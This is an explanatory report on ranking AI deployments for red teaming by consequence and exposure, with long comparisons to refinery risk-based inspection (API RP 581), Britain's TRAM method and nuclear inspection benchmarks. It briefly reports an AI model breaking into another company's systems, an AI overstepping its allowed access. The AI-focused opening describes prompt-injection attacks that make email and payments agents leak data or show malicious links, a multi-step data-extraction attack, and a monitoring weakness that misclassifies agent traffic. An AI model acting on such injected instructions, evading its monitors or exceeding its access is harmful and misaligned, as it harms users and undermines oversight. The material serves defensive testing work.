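# Deciding which AI deployments to red team first: ranking by consequence and exposure

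## What is being ranked, and why not everything can be tested

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker or a careless user might. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Computer security teams took up the practice from the 1980s. Few people in AI knew of it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it then spread quickly through the field. The work is slow and needs skilled people, and organisations and governments now run far more AI systems than those people can test. Someone therefore has to decide which systems get a deep test, a quick check or no test at all.

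### Four deployments of one model

Suppose a company with a two-person red team has built four systems on the same language model. A chatbot on its website answers customers' questions. A search tool answers employees' questions using the company's contracts and personnel files. A coding agent writes and runs changes to the company's software (an agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text). A payments agent reads the invoices that suppliers send by email and pays them.

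Each of the four is a deployment: one AI system in one use, with its model, instructions, tools, credentials, data and users. Consequence is the harm that would follow if the deployment failed or if somebody took it over. Exposure is how many people and how much untrusted content can reach the deployment, and how often. (US bank guidance uses "model exposure" differently, for the weight of a model's output in business decisions.)

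For an agent, consequence depends largely on permissions, autonomy and reach. Permissions are the actions its tools and credentials let it take and the data they let it access. Autonomy is how much it does without a person approving each step. Reach is everything it can affect, directly or through other systems and agents that rely on it.

| Deployment | Permissions | Autonomy | Reach | Exposure |
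|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Reads published help pages | Replies without review | Customers who act on its answers | Anyone on the internet |
| Document search | Reads contracts and personnel files | Answers without review, takes no other action | Staff who rely on the answers | Employees, and outside documents in the files |
| Coding agent | Edits and runs code | Runs code alone; an engineer approves each release | Every product that uses the code | Employees, and public code and web pages it reads |
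| Payments agent | Reads invoices, moves money | Pays small invoices alone; a clerk approves large ones | Bank accounts, suppliers, the ledger | Anyone who can email an invoice |

The chatbot has the widest exposure and the narrowest permissions. The payments agent has broad permissions and high exposure, since anyone with an email address can send it text. The coding agent is harder to rank because few people can address it directly, but a bad change could spread to every product.

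A ranking of models would put all four deployments in the same place, since they share one model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft's red team give a starker example. The same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and the medical use carries much greater risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two real exercises that differ in the same way. In one, an office assistant could send email and read private company data, and the danger was that an attacker could use a hidden instruction to make it send the data out. In the other, a chatbot could only talk to its users, and the danger was false legal advice, which might lead to a user being fined in court.

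Attackers have no reason to target only the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that they go for the weakest link. Parts that are each secure can be vulnerable in combination, though with proper controls engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts. Microsoft's testers found a weakness outside the model in a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a crafted file to reach the service's internal resources, which no test of the model alone would have revealed. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teaming for mostly testing models alone and neglecting the systems and people around them.

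Testing the model is still useful, because a weakness in it may be a weakness in all four deployments, so one test can inform four decisions. The model's abilities also determine which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be unable to read instructions in base64, a way of encoding text, so trying such attacks on it would probably waste effort. A larger model may understand them, and it also follows instructions more readily, which can make it easier to subvert. The ranking should therefore include what is known about the model as one attribute of each deployment.

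### What a red team does

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It describes each operation by the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack through, and the impact. To plan an operation, the testers start with a harm that matters and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it.

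Their worked example is an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction. The model often cannot distinguish its operator's instructions from the text it is meant to summarise, so it shows the user a malicious link, which the user may click. The payments agent has the same weakness, but with it money is at stake. Real operations can take several steps. In one, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such simple methods often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better.

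The actor does not have to be hostile. The team has posed as users in distress, including one who says they intend to self-harm, to see how a chatbot responds. The team thinks harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. This is a reason to keep the public chatbot in the ranking even though it cannot move money or change files.

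Cases like these are also why Microsoft still needs people for red teaming. Judging whether an answer about medicine or chemical weapons is dangerous takes a specialist. Testing in another language takes someone who knows what counts as harmful in that culture, and judging a reply to a grieving user takes some emotional intelligence. People also have to choose which risks to pursue and work out how several small weaknesses combine. Product teams fix the problems the red team finds, and the testers often have to attack the system again afterward.

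### How scarce testers are

Microsoft runs far too few red team operations to test each of its generative AI products and features separately. Its red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about 30% of them related to agents. That is roughly one operation for every 25 reviews, though the ratio is crude because the periods only partly overlap, one operation can cover several products, and a review may concern a single feature.

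Microsoft therefore already ranks its releases. Staff answer a short set of factual questions about each one, and the answers determine which requirements apply. The red team works on novel, high-impact technologies. Over the year, the company also used ten outside firms with general red teaming expertise, and eight firms and government institutes for subjects such as biological weapons. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026), Microsoft said that no single internal team could fully reproduce the expertise that the riskiest failures require, and announced gifts to 18 university labs.

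The US federal inventory is the best count of government AI uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 3,611 uses across 56 agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. Some of the growth comes from better reporting and some from NASA, whose entries rose by about 2,260% to 425, as FedScoop reported. Agencies must apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" uses, but they differ widely in how many such uses they disclose.

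There is less data on how long a test takes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent cases. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a setting that could cause the monitoring to misclassify agent traffic. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they gave substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

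If a thorough test takes one person three weeks, the two testers in the example could cover all four deployments in six weeks, provided nothing changed in the meantime. At that rate, a hundred deployments would take them about three years, and testing each of the 1,818 federal uses once would take roughly 120 people a year. These estimates probably overstate the work for simple uses, since METR's target was unusually complicated, but they leave out retesting after every fix, new tool or change of model.

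No reliable figures exist for how many people are qualified to red team AI deployments, how many deployments there are worldwide, or how many hours a typical product test takes. Charnock and colleagues say only that relatively few organisations can do assessments like METR's.

Demand on those organisations is rising. Illinois now requires large developers of the most advanced models to retain an outside auditor every year. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed dates with the White House for meeting commitments under a voluntary accord, including hiring an external auditor by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters story, the auditors are to "monitor model safety", and minimum internal standards for controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says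 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments also don't specify staff numbers or hours, so nobody can yet say how much skilled labour they will need.

These auditors will examine the developers' models and controls, so a company that only uses a model should not expect them to test its payments agent. But they may well come from the same small pool of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advises governments that introduce audit requirements to monitor whether there are enough auditors, and to consider training programmes or help for new entrants. More demand may eventually produce more testers, but it will not do so by the end of the month.

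### What automated testing relieves

Software can take over much of the repetition. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, generates variants of a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeated runs also give an estimate of how often a failure occurs, which would be hard to get by hand. IT Brief UK reported that RAMPART, a newer Microsoft tool, turns red team findings into repeatable tests. Once the two testers have found a way to fool the payments agent, software can try it again after every update while they work on something else.

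Scoring is the weak part of red teaming tools. CSET surveyed 23 tools for red teaming and related evaluation. More than half used an AI system to judge the replies, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and the survey found no discussion of the scores' reliability in the tools' documentation. Microsoft reports that its researchers found significant validity gaps in AI judging and in commonly used red teaming metrics. Each tool is also designed around a particular attack. A tool that tests whether an office assistant can be tricked into leaking data gives little information about whether the assistant might destroy something unprompted.

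So a clean automated result is reasonable grounds for leaving the document search alone for a while if its permissions are modest, but it is weak evidence that the payments agent is safe. Models have improved a lot since Microsoft's testers wrote in early 2025 that automation should not replace people, and automation can probably handle more of the testing now. But Microsoft still runs human-led tests on its novel, high-impact systems, and the investigators at OpenAI had trouble with their AI helpers as recently as this summer.

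### Two questions for whoever ranks

Whoever assigns the two testers has to ask where a failure would do the most harm and where an hour of testing would help most, which may not be the same place. A failure of the payments agent might harm the company more than any other. But if the testers attacked that agent thoroughly last month and nothing has changed since, another hour on it will add little. The hour could be more useful on the coding agent, which may have gained a new credential yesterday that nobody has examined.

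Testing is most useful when the result is in doubt and someone will act on it, and less useful when it confirms what the company should already assume. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise treating any language model that receives untrusted input as capable of producing arbitrary output. If the company follows that advice, it gains less from showing again that a hidden instruction can fool the payments agent than from lowering the amount the agent can pay without a clerk's approval.

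Existing advice covers harm in more detail than the value of testing. Sinha and colleagues tell red teams to estimate, before an engagement, what each AI asset is worth and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. That helps to find the worst expected loss, and scores for permissions, autonomy and reach can make the estimate more systematic. To divide testing hours, teams must also judge what a test would reveal. Published practice offers little help with either task. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage.

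Process plant operators and bank supervisors have faced the same shortage for much longer. A refinery has more vessels and pipes than its inspectors can open, so many plants now use risk-based inspection, in which they decide what to inspect, how and when from the probability and consequence of failure instead of following a fixed calendar. Bank supervisors have to divide a limited staff of examiners among institutions that differ greatly in size and condition. Both fields have documented their methods in detail, and researchers can check the rankings against past leaks or bank failures. The two fields resemble AI deployments in different ways. Plant engineers deal with physical damage that can spread from one piece of equipment to the next, while bank examiners deal with organisations that change between visits and can respond to being watched. Neither method can be used unchanged, because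 an attacker, unlike corrosion, might deliberately seek out whatever nobody inspected.

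## How process plants calculate which equipment to inspect

Refineries and chemical plants keep flammable and toxic fluids under pressure in steel equipment that corrodes. Inspectors can measure how much of the steel's thickness is left, but much of that work has to wait until the plant shuts down. Until the early 1990s, US plants set their inspection priorities by condition alone, as Kaley recalls in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology* (2025). They used a pipe's condition to judge how likely it was to fail, and did not consider what a leak would do. A badly corroded water line could be inspected before a pipe in better condition that carried poisonous gas.

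In 1993, after several serious accidents and new federal rules on process safety, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade body, brought together more than 20 companies to find a better method. The project produced two documents. Recommended Practice (RP) 580 sets out what any credible programme of risk-based inspection must contain. It has no formulas, as Gul notes in *Statistical Risk-Based Inspection* (2025), and companies can comply using any method whose basis they document. California's workplace safety rules incorporate it by reference, according to *Petition 593*. RP 581 supplies one such method in full. Its sponsors wanted a method that inspectors and plant engineers could use without training in statistics, according to *Examining the Latest Changes to API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (Kaley, 2016).

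Ranking is useful because risk is concentrated. In *API RP 581 Risk-based Inspection Technology*, Kaley (2009) attributes 80–90% of a typical processing unit's risk to 10–20% of its equipment. A plant can therefore shift inspection effort from the rest of the equipment to those items. API's inspection codes allow owners to lengthen or shorten the standard inspection intervals based on a thorough risk assessment (Inspectioneering, *Risk Based Inspection Planning*, 2014).

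### The formula

RP 581 counts any leak to the atmosphere, or any rupture, as a failure. Two multiplications give the risk:

probability of failure = generic failure frequency × damage factor × management systems factor

risk = probability of failure × consequence of failure

The generic failure frequency is an industry-wide average for a type of equipment. For the vessel in the example below, it is 0.0000306 a year, or about one failure in 33,000 years of vessel operation. The damage factor scales that average to reflect the condition of the individual item. The management systems factor reflects how well the site runs its maintenance and inspection. Companies usually set one value for a whole site or unit, so it raises or lowers every score there together without changing their ranking.

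Engineers estimate the consequence of a leak by considering four representative hole sizes, from a small puncture to a rupture, and using event trees (branching diagrams of what could happen next) to weigh the possible outcomes. A flammable release may end in a pool fire, a fireball or an explosion, and the engineers estimate the area in which heat or blast would hurt people and damage equipment. For toxic gas, they model how far the cloud spreads and how long people would breathe it. They express consequence as an area or a sum of money, so risk has units of square feet per year or dollars per year.

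RP 581 treats consequence as constant over time (Kaley, 2009), but the damage factor rises as damage accumulates. Risk therefore rises until somebody inspects the item.

### One vessel, worked through

Kaley (2014), in *API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Methodology*, gives the example of a steel cylinder five feet across. Its wall was half an inch thick when new, and engineers expect it to lose 0.005 inches a year. At that rate, the wall would lose a quarter of its thickness in 25 years and be exactly at its minimum design thickness.

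The expected rate may be wrong, so the method considers three possibilities: the metal is thinning as expected, twice as fast, or four times as fast. A structural model gives the chance of failure in each case. The overall probability of failure is the average of these chances, weighted by how likely each case is, and an inspection changes those weights.

| True thinning rate | Wall lost in 25 years | Chance of failure in that case | Weight with no inspection | Weight after one highly effective inspection |
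|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 0.125 in | 0.04% | 50% | 94% |
| Twice as fast | 0.25 in | 2.2% | 30% | 5.6% |
| Four times as fast | 0.5 in | 86% | 20% | 0.4% |

The last row covers a case that the engineers think unlikely but cannot rule out, in which the vessel has no wall left. That case accounts for about 96% of the uninspected vessel's probability of failure.

The new weights come from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability using new evidence. Suppose a highly effective inspection indicates the expected rate. The method assumes that the probability of this result is 90% if the true rate is as expected, 9% if it is double that and 1% if it is four times that. Multiplying each starting weight by the matching probability gives 0.45, 0.027 and 0.002. Dividing each product by their total, 0.479, gives the new weights in the last column.

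With these weights, the average chance of failure is 17.9% for the uninspected vessel and 0.52% for the inspected one. Kaley divides both by a fixed constant, 0.000156, to get damage factors of 1,145 and 33. Multiplying each damage factor by the generic failure frequency, with the management factor left at 1, gives a yearly probability of failure of 3.5% without the inspection and about 0.1% with it.

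An inspection leaves the metal unchanged but reduces uncertainty about the damage. The American Petroleum Institute's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) states explicitly that inspection does not itself reduce risk. If an inspector found a wall thinning at four times the expected rate, the calculated risk would rise, and only a repair or gentler operating conditions would bring it down. Red teaming a payments agent works the same way. A clean report lowers the agent's estimated risk by ruling out bad cases, but after a bad report, the estimate won't fall until someone fixes the agent.

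The 50–30–20 split is for rates taken from published tables or expert opinion. If the plant has extensive field data, or has kept test strips of the same metal in the process for at least five years, Kaley's starting weights are 80%, 15% and 5%, which would cut the uninspected damage factor from 1,145 to about 300.

### How good an inspection has to be

RP 581 grades inspections from A (highly effective) to E (ineffective, or no inspection), and the grade depends on the damage the inspectors are looking for. ReliaWiki's *Probability of Failure* gives an example from the 2008 edition in which a grade A inspection for general thinning inside a vessel involves removing some of the internal parts, examining 50–100% of the surface and taking thickness measurements. A few spot measurements, however accurate, would probably miss thinning confined to less than a tenth of the affected area.

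Kaley's example stops at the probability of failure. To get a date, suppose that a failure would cost $10 million and that the company accepts a risk of up to $30,000 a year from this vessel. (Both sums are invented.) The vessel then reaches its target when the probability of failure is 0.3% a year, which corresponds to a damage factor of 98. Running Kaley's formulas for other years and other grades of inspection, with all thinning measured from the original half inch, gives these results:

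| Inspection on record | Damage factor in year 25 | Year in which risk reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,145 | 14 |
| One fairly effective (C) | 615 | 16 |
| One usually effective (B) | 278 | 18 |
| One highly effective (A) | 33 | 32 |

A fairly effective inspection postpones the next one by about two years, and a highly effective one by about 18, because only the highly effective one comes close to ruling out that the wall has gone. Two mediocre inspections are a poor substitute for one good one here, and two shallow tests of an AI agent may likewise be a poor substitute for one deep test.

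Planning software does this search automatically. In Cenosco's *RBI 581 Overview*, the program increases the equipment's age until risk exceeds the target, which gives the longest permissible interval. *3rd Edition of the API 581 RBI Standard*, by Topalis, Smialkowski and Cornic, describes how the software then recommends the least effective grade of inspection that will keep risk below the target until a chosen date. This plant would need only a grade B inspection if its following shutdown were in year 17, but a grade A inspection if it were in year 20.

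Plants check such dates against other limits. At the expected rate, the vessel thins to its minimum design thickness in year 25, seven years before the last date in the table. Kaley says the method's developers meant to let equipment run below that thickness if its failure would do very little harm, but engineers need to check the thickness of anything else separately. The law may also limit the time between inspections. The French gas plant that Topalis and colleagues studied must inspect its pressure equipment at least every six years and requalify it, usually with a pressure test, every twelve. The plant can use its risk calculations to schedule an inspection earlier or change what inspectors look for, but not to delay an inspection past the legal maximum.

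### Risk matrices

Many plants show the results on a 5 × 5 grid of probability and consequence categories, coloured from low risk to high. In the 2016 edition of RP 581, the middle categories each span a factor of ten. With no inspection in 25 years, the example vessel falls in probability category 5, the highest. A grade B or C inspection lowers it to category 4, and a grade A inspection lowers it to category 3.

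A grid is easy to explain to a plant manager, but it discards information. For example, of two other vessels of the same type, one might have a damage factor of 12 and cost $1.1 million if it failed, while the other has a damage factor of 9 and would cost $9 million. Both costs fall in the same consequence category, but only the first vessel's damage factor is above the dividing line of 10, so the grid puts that vessel in the higher cell. Yet the first vessel's risk is about $400 a year, and the second's is nearly $2,500.

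The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such errors come from the design of matrices in general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. When more likely hazards tend to be less severe, it can do worse than picking at random. This pattern would be common among AI deployments if companies give the public weak tools and keep powerful ones for their staff, so a grid of exposure against permissions needs particular care.

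RP 581 users can avoid most of this because, unlike organisations that only assign categories, they have numbers for probability and consequence. Cenosco's software offers an iso-risk plot instead of the matrix. It shows each item as a point, with lines joining combinations of probability and consequence that have equal risk.

### Whether a generic frequency means anything

A more basic criticism concerns the first term in the formula, the generic failure frequency. In *Five Fatal Flaws in API RP 581*, the corrosion engineer Henk Helle argues, among other objections, that this frequency is an average over many vessels and not a property of any particular one. Those vessels have different fluids, steels and histories, and most have little in common with the vessel being inspected. A vessel fails because of its own corrosion, so the average adds nothing if engineers know how fast that vessel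 is corroding.

The worked example gives some support to this objection. The structural model had already calculated a 17.9% probability of failure for the uninspected vessel from its dimensions, pressure and possible thinning. Dividing this by one constant and multiplying by another lowered it to 3.5%, a fivefold reduction that nothing about the vessel justifies. A related oddity was that the older damage factor table had a minimum of 1, so even a vessel with no active damage scored no better than average. Kaley's revision lowered the minimum to 0.1.

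The averages are also hard to establish. Alvarado (2014), chief editor of the trade journal *Inspectioneering*, reported on an Italian review of failure frequencies from American, European and other sources going back to 1970. The review stressed that risk analysis depends heavily on good figures and that credible ones are difficult to find.

The method's defenders reply that it is meant for setting priorities. Kaley (2014) says the main purpose of the probability calculation is to find items that are more likely to fail than average, and that greater statistical precision would add little to inspection planning. The original sponsors said from the start that they were not writing a reference work on full quantitative risk assessment. This defense works for ranking similar vessels, because they all share the same generic frequency and an error in it doesn't change their order.

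This answer is weaker when a plant compares vessels with pipes or tanks, which have their own generic frequencies, or compares risk with a fixed target. If the true generic frequency were double the published one, the uninspected vessel in the example would reach its target in year 13 instead of 14, and the one with a grade A inspection in year 28 instead of 32. If it were ten times the published one, they would reach their targets in years 11 and 18. An uninspected vessel's damage factor climbs so steeply that an error in the generic frequency changes the date little, but the same error could shift a well-inspected vessel's date by more than a decade.

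AI deployments have no published generic failure frequency. Anyone who adapts the formula can use it to rank similar deployments, but should be much more cautious about using it to estimate a probability or set a test date.

### The proposal to retire RP 581

The American Petroleum Institute (API) published a fourth edition of RP 581 in January 2025. Fuji, Kobayashi and Tanaka (2025) compared it with the third edition and found the same basic approach to risk, with updates to the treatment of thinning and cracking. API described the procedures as "quantitative" in 2016 but as "semiquantitative" in *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2025). The newer word seems more accurate, because the method calculates its numbers from industry averages, a few standard damage cases and graded judgements about inspections.

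That summer Kaley, who had worked on the method for decades, proposed that API stop developing it and put the committee's effort into fully quantitative models. Kaley credits RP 581 with greatly reducing leaks over 30 years, but says that unexpected leaks continue and that computers can now do what the designers of the 1990s could not. BIC Magazine's *It's Time to Evolve RBI Beyond 30 Year Old Technology* argues that RP 581 uses single values where it should use ranges, makes little use of decades of thickness readings, and does not change the calculated risk when a process runs outside its safe limits. It adds that plants get most of the benefit in the first five to ten years, and that further adjustments may reorder the inspections slightly without preventing many failures.

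The summary is sponsored content for Pinnacle, Kaley's employer, which sells a quantitative model of the kind Kaley recommends. That is a reason to discount the promised gains, but the listed weaknesses are specific enough for other engineers to check. Inspectioneering's *Next Generation RBI Using Explainable AI (XAI)* (2025) proposes dropping the risk target, which it calls "somewhat arbitrary", and choosing the plan with the lowest total cost of inspections and expected failures. The target of $30,000 a year in the example was arbitrary, and it determined every date in the table.

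Alvarado (2025) is more cautious in *Editor's Note*, writing that plants may adopt statistics and AI gradually or all at once, but that any method must still satisfy RP 580, be technically defensible, and bring enough improvement to justify the burden. A simple formula has an advantage here because an inspector who doubts the result can redo it by hand.

### How a regulator rationed its own inspectors

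A regulator responsible for thousands of plants cannot model every vessel, as a plant owner can, so it has to decide which sites to visit and what to examine there. Britain's Health and Safety Executive faced this problem in 1999, when new regulations on major accidents gave it about 9,000 sites to oversee, about 300 of them in the most hazardous class. It had to inspect the sites and assess the safety reports that companies submitted. It had also begun charging companies for its work, so it needed to treat similar sites alike.

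Naylor, Maddison and Stansfield (2000), in *TRAM*, describe the method it developed with the consultancy AEA Technology. TRAM stands for Technical Risk Audit Methodology. It has no clock and no corrosion rate. It compares the protection a site has against an accident with the protection it needs, using three scores on a logarithmic scale, where each step of one means a factor of ten:

- The frequency class scores how rarely the initial fault occurs. A fault expected once in 100 years is class 2.
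- The consequence category scores how bad the accident would be. A small fire that might kill one worker is category 4, and a catastrophe with many deaths is category 7.
- Each line of defence, such as a relief valve or an emergency shutdown system, has a rating for its reliability. One that fails one time in ten scores 1, and one that fails one time in 100 scores 2.

The required protection is the consequence category minus the frequency class. Suppose a hose at a gas depot leaks once in 100 years (class 2) and the leak could cause a category 6 accident. The site needs a protection score of 4. If it has a shut-off valve that fails one time in 100 (2 points) and an alarm that fails one time in ten (1 point), it is one point short. The accident is then ten times more likely than the regulator would accept, happening once in 100,000 years instead of once in a million.

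The consequence category incorporates the tolerable level of risk. Suppose the regulator will accept one accident with multiple deaths in a million years, and about ten different faults could cause one. Each fault may then cause such an accident only once in ten million (10^7) years, so the accident is category 7. Inspectors can do the remaining calculations by addition and subtraction.

An inspector starts with the company's safety report, draws the paths from fault to accident and enters the scores. On site, the inspector examines each line of defence and rates its actual condition using a standard list of descriptions. The software ranks the paths by how far the available protection exceeds what is required. If the protection falls short, or exceeds the requirement by less than about 1, the path needs further investigation, possibly including a full quantitative risk assessment. Inspectors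 can therefore focus on particular weak defences as well as whole sites, and the company can see why an inspector has come back.

An earlier version of TRAM had produced consistent results, but its developers had tried it only on liquefied petroleum gas installations. TRAM added standard accident paths so that inspectors at different kinds of plant would make the same assumptions. Inspectors still use engineering judgement to choose the paths and rate the defences, so their scores can differ.

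The addition is valid only if the defences fail independently. If the valve and the alarm at the gas depot share a power supply, one fault can disable both, and together they may protect the depot little better than the valve alone. An attacker can cause the same problem on purpose. A forged invoice that fools the payments agent may also fool the clerk who approves large payments, so two defences that each stop nine forgeries in ten might together stop far fewer than 99 in 100.

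## How far plant rankings agree, and what they miss

To get a number from RP 581 or any similar method, engineers first have to decide which kinds of damage a vessel could suffer, how fast each is progressing and how much past inspections revealed. Two competent teams may decide differently. Britain's Health and Safety Executive was concerned that plants were using very different planning systems, and that the choice of system might change the result for the same equipment.

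A ranking can be accurate in three senses: independent assessors put the same equipment at the top, they agree on what damage an inspector should look for there, and the top-ranked equipment is what later fails. British and European researchers have measured how far assessors agree on risk and, less fully, on damage, but in these comparisons they did not check whether the top-ranked equipment later leaked.

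### Seven organisations and a molecular sieve vessel

The regulator's Health and Safety Laboratory ran a round robin, in which several organisations separately assess the same cases. The exercise had four case studies and seven participants (HSE, 2002). The laboratory did not send every case to every participant, so some comparisons are based on fewer than seven assessments.

One case was a molecular sieve vessel, which holds a porous material that removes water or impurities from a fluid. Most participants rated its risk as high but disagreed about why. No more than three judged any one damage mechanism (a process, such as corrosion or fatigue, that weakens the metal) to be active. HSE called the agreement on risk "possibly fortuitous".

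A manager who saw only the risk ratings would not have noticed this. It showed in the inspection plans, which ranged from inspecting one part immediately to allowing up to 16 years between some checks. Those two proposals may have concerned different checks, so they do not necessarily contradict each other, but the vessel's treatment would still have depended heavily on which organisation the plant had hired.

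The expected damage determines how inspectors should look for it. ENIQ (2024), the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, gives an example from nuclear plants. For some pipe welds, long-established American rules require an examination of the outer surface. Most damage to pipes begins on the inner surface, so inspectors following those rules would find such a crack only once it had grown through the wall. An ultrasonic examination of the inner part of the wall could find it earlier. A plant can therefore choose the right pipe, inspect it on time and still miss the damage. Testers could make the same mistake with the payments agent if they spent three weeks trying to make it write offensive text and never sent it a forged invoice.

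The round robin also revealed faults in the tools. One program's inputs included the number of equipment inspections but not their findings. Such software could give an inspection that found severe corrosion as much credit as one that found the metal in good condition.

Averaging could also hide a high safety consequence. Suppose a vessel scores 5 out of 5 for harm to people, but 1 for lost production and 1 for repair costs. Its average is 2.3, so it would rank below a vessel that scores 3 on everything, even though its failure would do much more harm to people. Using the highest score instead of the average would avoid this.

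Four cases are too few to show how often assessors disagree, and the software may have improved over the past 20-plus years. Still, the molecular sieve vessel shows that assessors can give the same rating for different reasons.

### Six ways to choose pipes at one reactor

Nuclear operators offer a more controlled comparison because they maintain a probabilistic safety assessment, a model of the chains of events that could damage the reactor core. In 2005 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency launched the RISMET benchmark. The more than 20 participating organisations included utilities, regulators and research bodies, according to *Final Results of the RISMET Project* (2013). They aimed to apply several planning methods to the same pipes for the first time.

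They used four piping systems at Ringhals 4, a pressurised water reactor in Sweden: reactor coolant, residual heat removal, main steam and condensate. They wanted all safety classes, a variety of damage mechanisms, and some systems where risk-based planning had greatly increased or reduced the number of inspections. They compared six approaches:

- Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code has fixed rules, which set inspections mainly by a component's safety class.
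- The Swedish regulator's scheme scores consequence by a pipe's position relative to the reactor vessel and the isolation valves, and combines this with a score for likely damage.
- The Pressurised Water Reactor Owners Group, an industry body, calculates failure probabilities with a computer model of cracking and thinning, then takes the consequences from the plant's safety assessment.
- A variant of the Owners Group method adapts it to Swedish regulations.
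- EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, places pipes on a grid according to the damage mechanisms present and the chance that a failure would lead to core damage.
- Code Case N-716 simplifies EPRI's method by starting from a preset list of important locations.

*RISMET Project* reports "some significant differences" between the risk-based methods, but found that their rankings and inspection sites differed only slightly. These differences had little effect on risk.

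This is reassuring, but it has two possible explanations. The methods may all have found the few pipes that account for most of the risk, and disagreed only about pipes that hardly matter. Or the calculated risk may have depended little on where inspectors looked. In either case, the risk was calculated rather than based on a count of leaks, so damage that nobody had modelled could not have affected the comparison.

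The risk-based methods found important sections of pipe that approaches without a safety assessment ignored. Under the fixed rules, a component's class depends broadly on how close it is to the reactor. A low-class water pipe may therefore escape inspection even if a burst would flood a room of safety equipment. ENIQ reports that some plants responded to such findings by moving the pipe. Another plant fitted a flow restrictor to its fire protection piping, which limited the damage a break could do while leaving enough water to fight a fire. These changes can be better than inspection because they reduce the harm if the pipe fails.

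### Beyond pipes: five components, six methods

ENIQ's *Benchmark of Risk-Informed In-Service Inspection Approaches* (2026) extends the comparison to tanks, valves and a large pressure vessel. Its five components come from a reactor that has operated since 1983. The boron injection tank supplies a solution that slows the nuclear reaction in an emergency. The refuelling water tank feeds the emergency cooling systems. The pressuriser keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure, and its failure could cause a large loss of coolant. The other two components are valves, one in the condensate system and one in the feedwater system, and the failure of either would only shut the plant down.

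The researchers applied six risk-based methods on paper and converted the results to a common scale. They left out a seventh, a newer ASME framework, because they lacked the inputs it needs. As far as they knew, nobody had tried it on any plant.

| Method | Boron injection tank | Refuelling water tank | Pressuriser | Condensate valve | Feedwater valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish regulator | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
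| EPRI | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Owners Group | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Canadian standard | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Code Case N-716 | Low | High | High | Low | Low |
| US rule 50.69 | Low | High | High | Low | Low |
| ASME fixed rules | Internal examination | Visual check only | Internal examination | None | None |

The six methods give the same rating for two of the five components. The refuelling water tank gets every possible rating, mostly because of rules that have little to do with the tank. The Swedish method puts everything beyond the second isolation valve from the reactor in its lowest group. N-716 and the US rule have no medium rating, so a component that matters to safety must be rated high. The US rule also leaves out the probability of failure, because the industry considered it more cost-effective not to estimate it. As a result,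 the rule ignores the likely damage that led to a medium rating for the condensate valve elsewhere.

ENIQ sees general agreement in these results and says this is unsurprising because many of the methods are related to EPRI's. The Canadian standard uses EPRI's grid, and N-716 and the US rule simplify EPRI's method. The Owners Group's software can model only pipes, so the researchers approximated its failure ratings using EPRI's approach. The table is therefore weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be. Similarly, if a company checked its ranking of AI deployments with a second scorecard adapted from the first, a matching result would be weak support.

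#### What the shared ratings conceal

The assessments of the condensate valve have the same problem as those of the molecular sieve vessel. EPRI's method, the Canadian standard and the Owners Group's method all put the valve in the same cell of the grid, with a low consequence and a high chance of failure. But the assessments using the EPRI and Canadian methods listed sudden temperature changes combined with water hammer, a pressure surge in the pipe, as the damage mechanism, while the Owners Group assessment listed flow-accelerated corrosion, in which moving water thins the metal. An inspector measuring wall thickness to look for thinning might not find a crack caused by repeated heating and cooling.

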